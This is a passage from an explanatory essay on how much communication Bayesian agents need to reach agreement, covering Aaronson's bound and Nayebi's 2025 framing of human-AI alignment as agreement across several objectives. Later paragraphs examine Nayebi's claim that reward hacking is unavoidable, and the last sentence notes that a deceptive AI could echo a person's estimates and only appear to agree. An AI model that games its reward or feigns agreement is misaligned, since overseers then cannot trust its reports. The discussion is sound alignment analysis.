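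| Alice: 1/3 | The card is not 4, or she would now be certain |
| Bob: 1/3 | They agree |

Alice gives the same number twice, but Bob changes his mind the second time because she has not changed hers.

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how long such conversations need to be. If the agents only have to come within ε of each other, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of messages they need is at most on the order of

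$$\frac{1}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2}$$

This is about 2,000 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, up to a constant factor, and it does not depend on how many states the world can be in. Aaronson concluded that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement. By contrast, if Alice and Bob each held a string of $n$ bits and wanted to estimate a typical function of both strings to within 0.1, they would have to exchange on the order of $n$ bits.

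Agreement is easier than accuracy because agents can agree without being right. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private and want to know whether the coins match. Both say 1/2, so they agree immediately, even though their combined information would settle the question. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a condition that rules out such cases. Roughly, each agent's information must be worth less the more the other already knows. When this condition holds, agents who agree are also accurate, and they stay close to agreement. Without it, they can nearly agree for many steps and then disagree sharply.

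Agreeing on what to do can be harder than agreeing on a probability. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) considers two agents that keep telling each other which action they expect to be best until they agree. This exchange can take arbitrarily many bits, even for problems that need little communication. For problems that need more, the value of the action they agree on can fall exponentially with the amount of communication needed.

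### Agreement without a common prior

A person and an AI system are unlikely to start with a common prior. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops this assumption and treats alignment as agreement about several objectives at once. There are $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, and $M$ tasks. For each task, the agents estimate how good the outcome is on a scale from 0 to 1, and their estimates have to come within ε of each other with high probability. If each task has at most $D$ possible states, Nayebi proves that ideal agents can agree after a number of messages of at most the order of

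$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2 \delta^2}$$

Here δ is the total probability of failure. For two agents and one task, this reduces to the order of $D + 1/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$. The new term $D$ appears because the agents must first find a common prior. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the other term is 40,000, but $D$ is about a billion if a state is described by thirty yes-or-no facts.

That is an upper bound, so the agents might be able to agree with fewer messages. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, which shows that if the number of tasks or agents is exponential, any protocol needs exponential communication, however much computing power the agents have. This is partly why his corrigible agent has only five objectives.

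Nayebi then considers agents with limited computation whose messages contain noise, which represents unclear intentions. These agents cannot calculate their expectations exactly, so they estimate them by sampling ways the conversation might have gone. They can still agree with high probability, but the running time of his protocol grows exponentially with the number of states, tasks and agents. The number of states is itself exponential in the number of facts that describe them, so the running time can be doubly exponential in the number of facts.

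Nayebi also claims that reward hacking is unavoidable in large state spaces when agents can examine only a limited sample of states, because they will miss some rare states where the outcome is very bad. For example, a million samples from a billion states cover at most 0.1 per cent of them. This is a good argument against relying on uniform testing, and for testing the most dangerous situations more heavily. But a trained system may still behave well in a state it has never encountered if it has learned a rule that applies there, so the number of unseen states does not determine how often it will exploit errors in its reward.

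The model also differs from real training. Developers show a neural network examples and rely on it to generalise, rather than discussing each state with it. This can take far fewer examples than there are states if similar states call for similar behaviour, but a worst-case bound must also hold when they do not. Unlike a person rating a chatbot's answers, Nayebi's agents know what information each of them could have started with, and they update their beliefs exactly, or by careful sampling when their computation is limited.

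Nayebi presents debate as a special case of his framework in which the two AI systems must agree exactly. But in the game Irving and colleagues proposed, the debaters may disagree to the end, and the judge decides between them.

Agreement in this model concerns only estimates, and an AI system's actions may not match its estimates. Agreement counts as success even if the person has adopted the system's mistaken view. The model also assumes that the agents are trying to agree, so their messages may be noisy but are never deliberately misleading. A deceptive system could repeat the person's own estimates and appear to agree at once.
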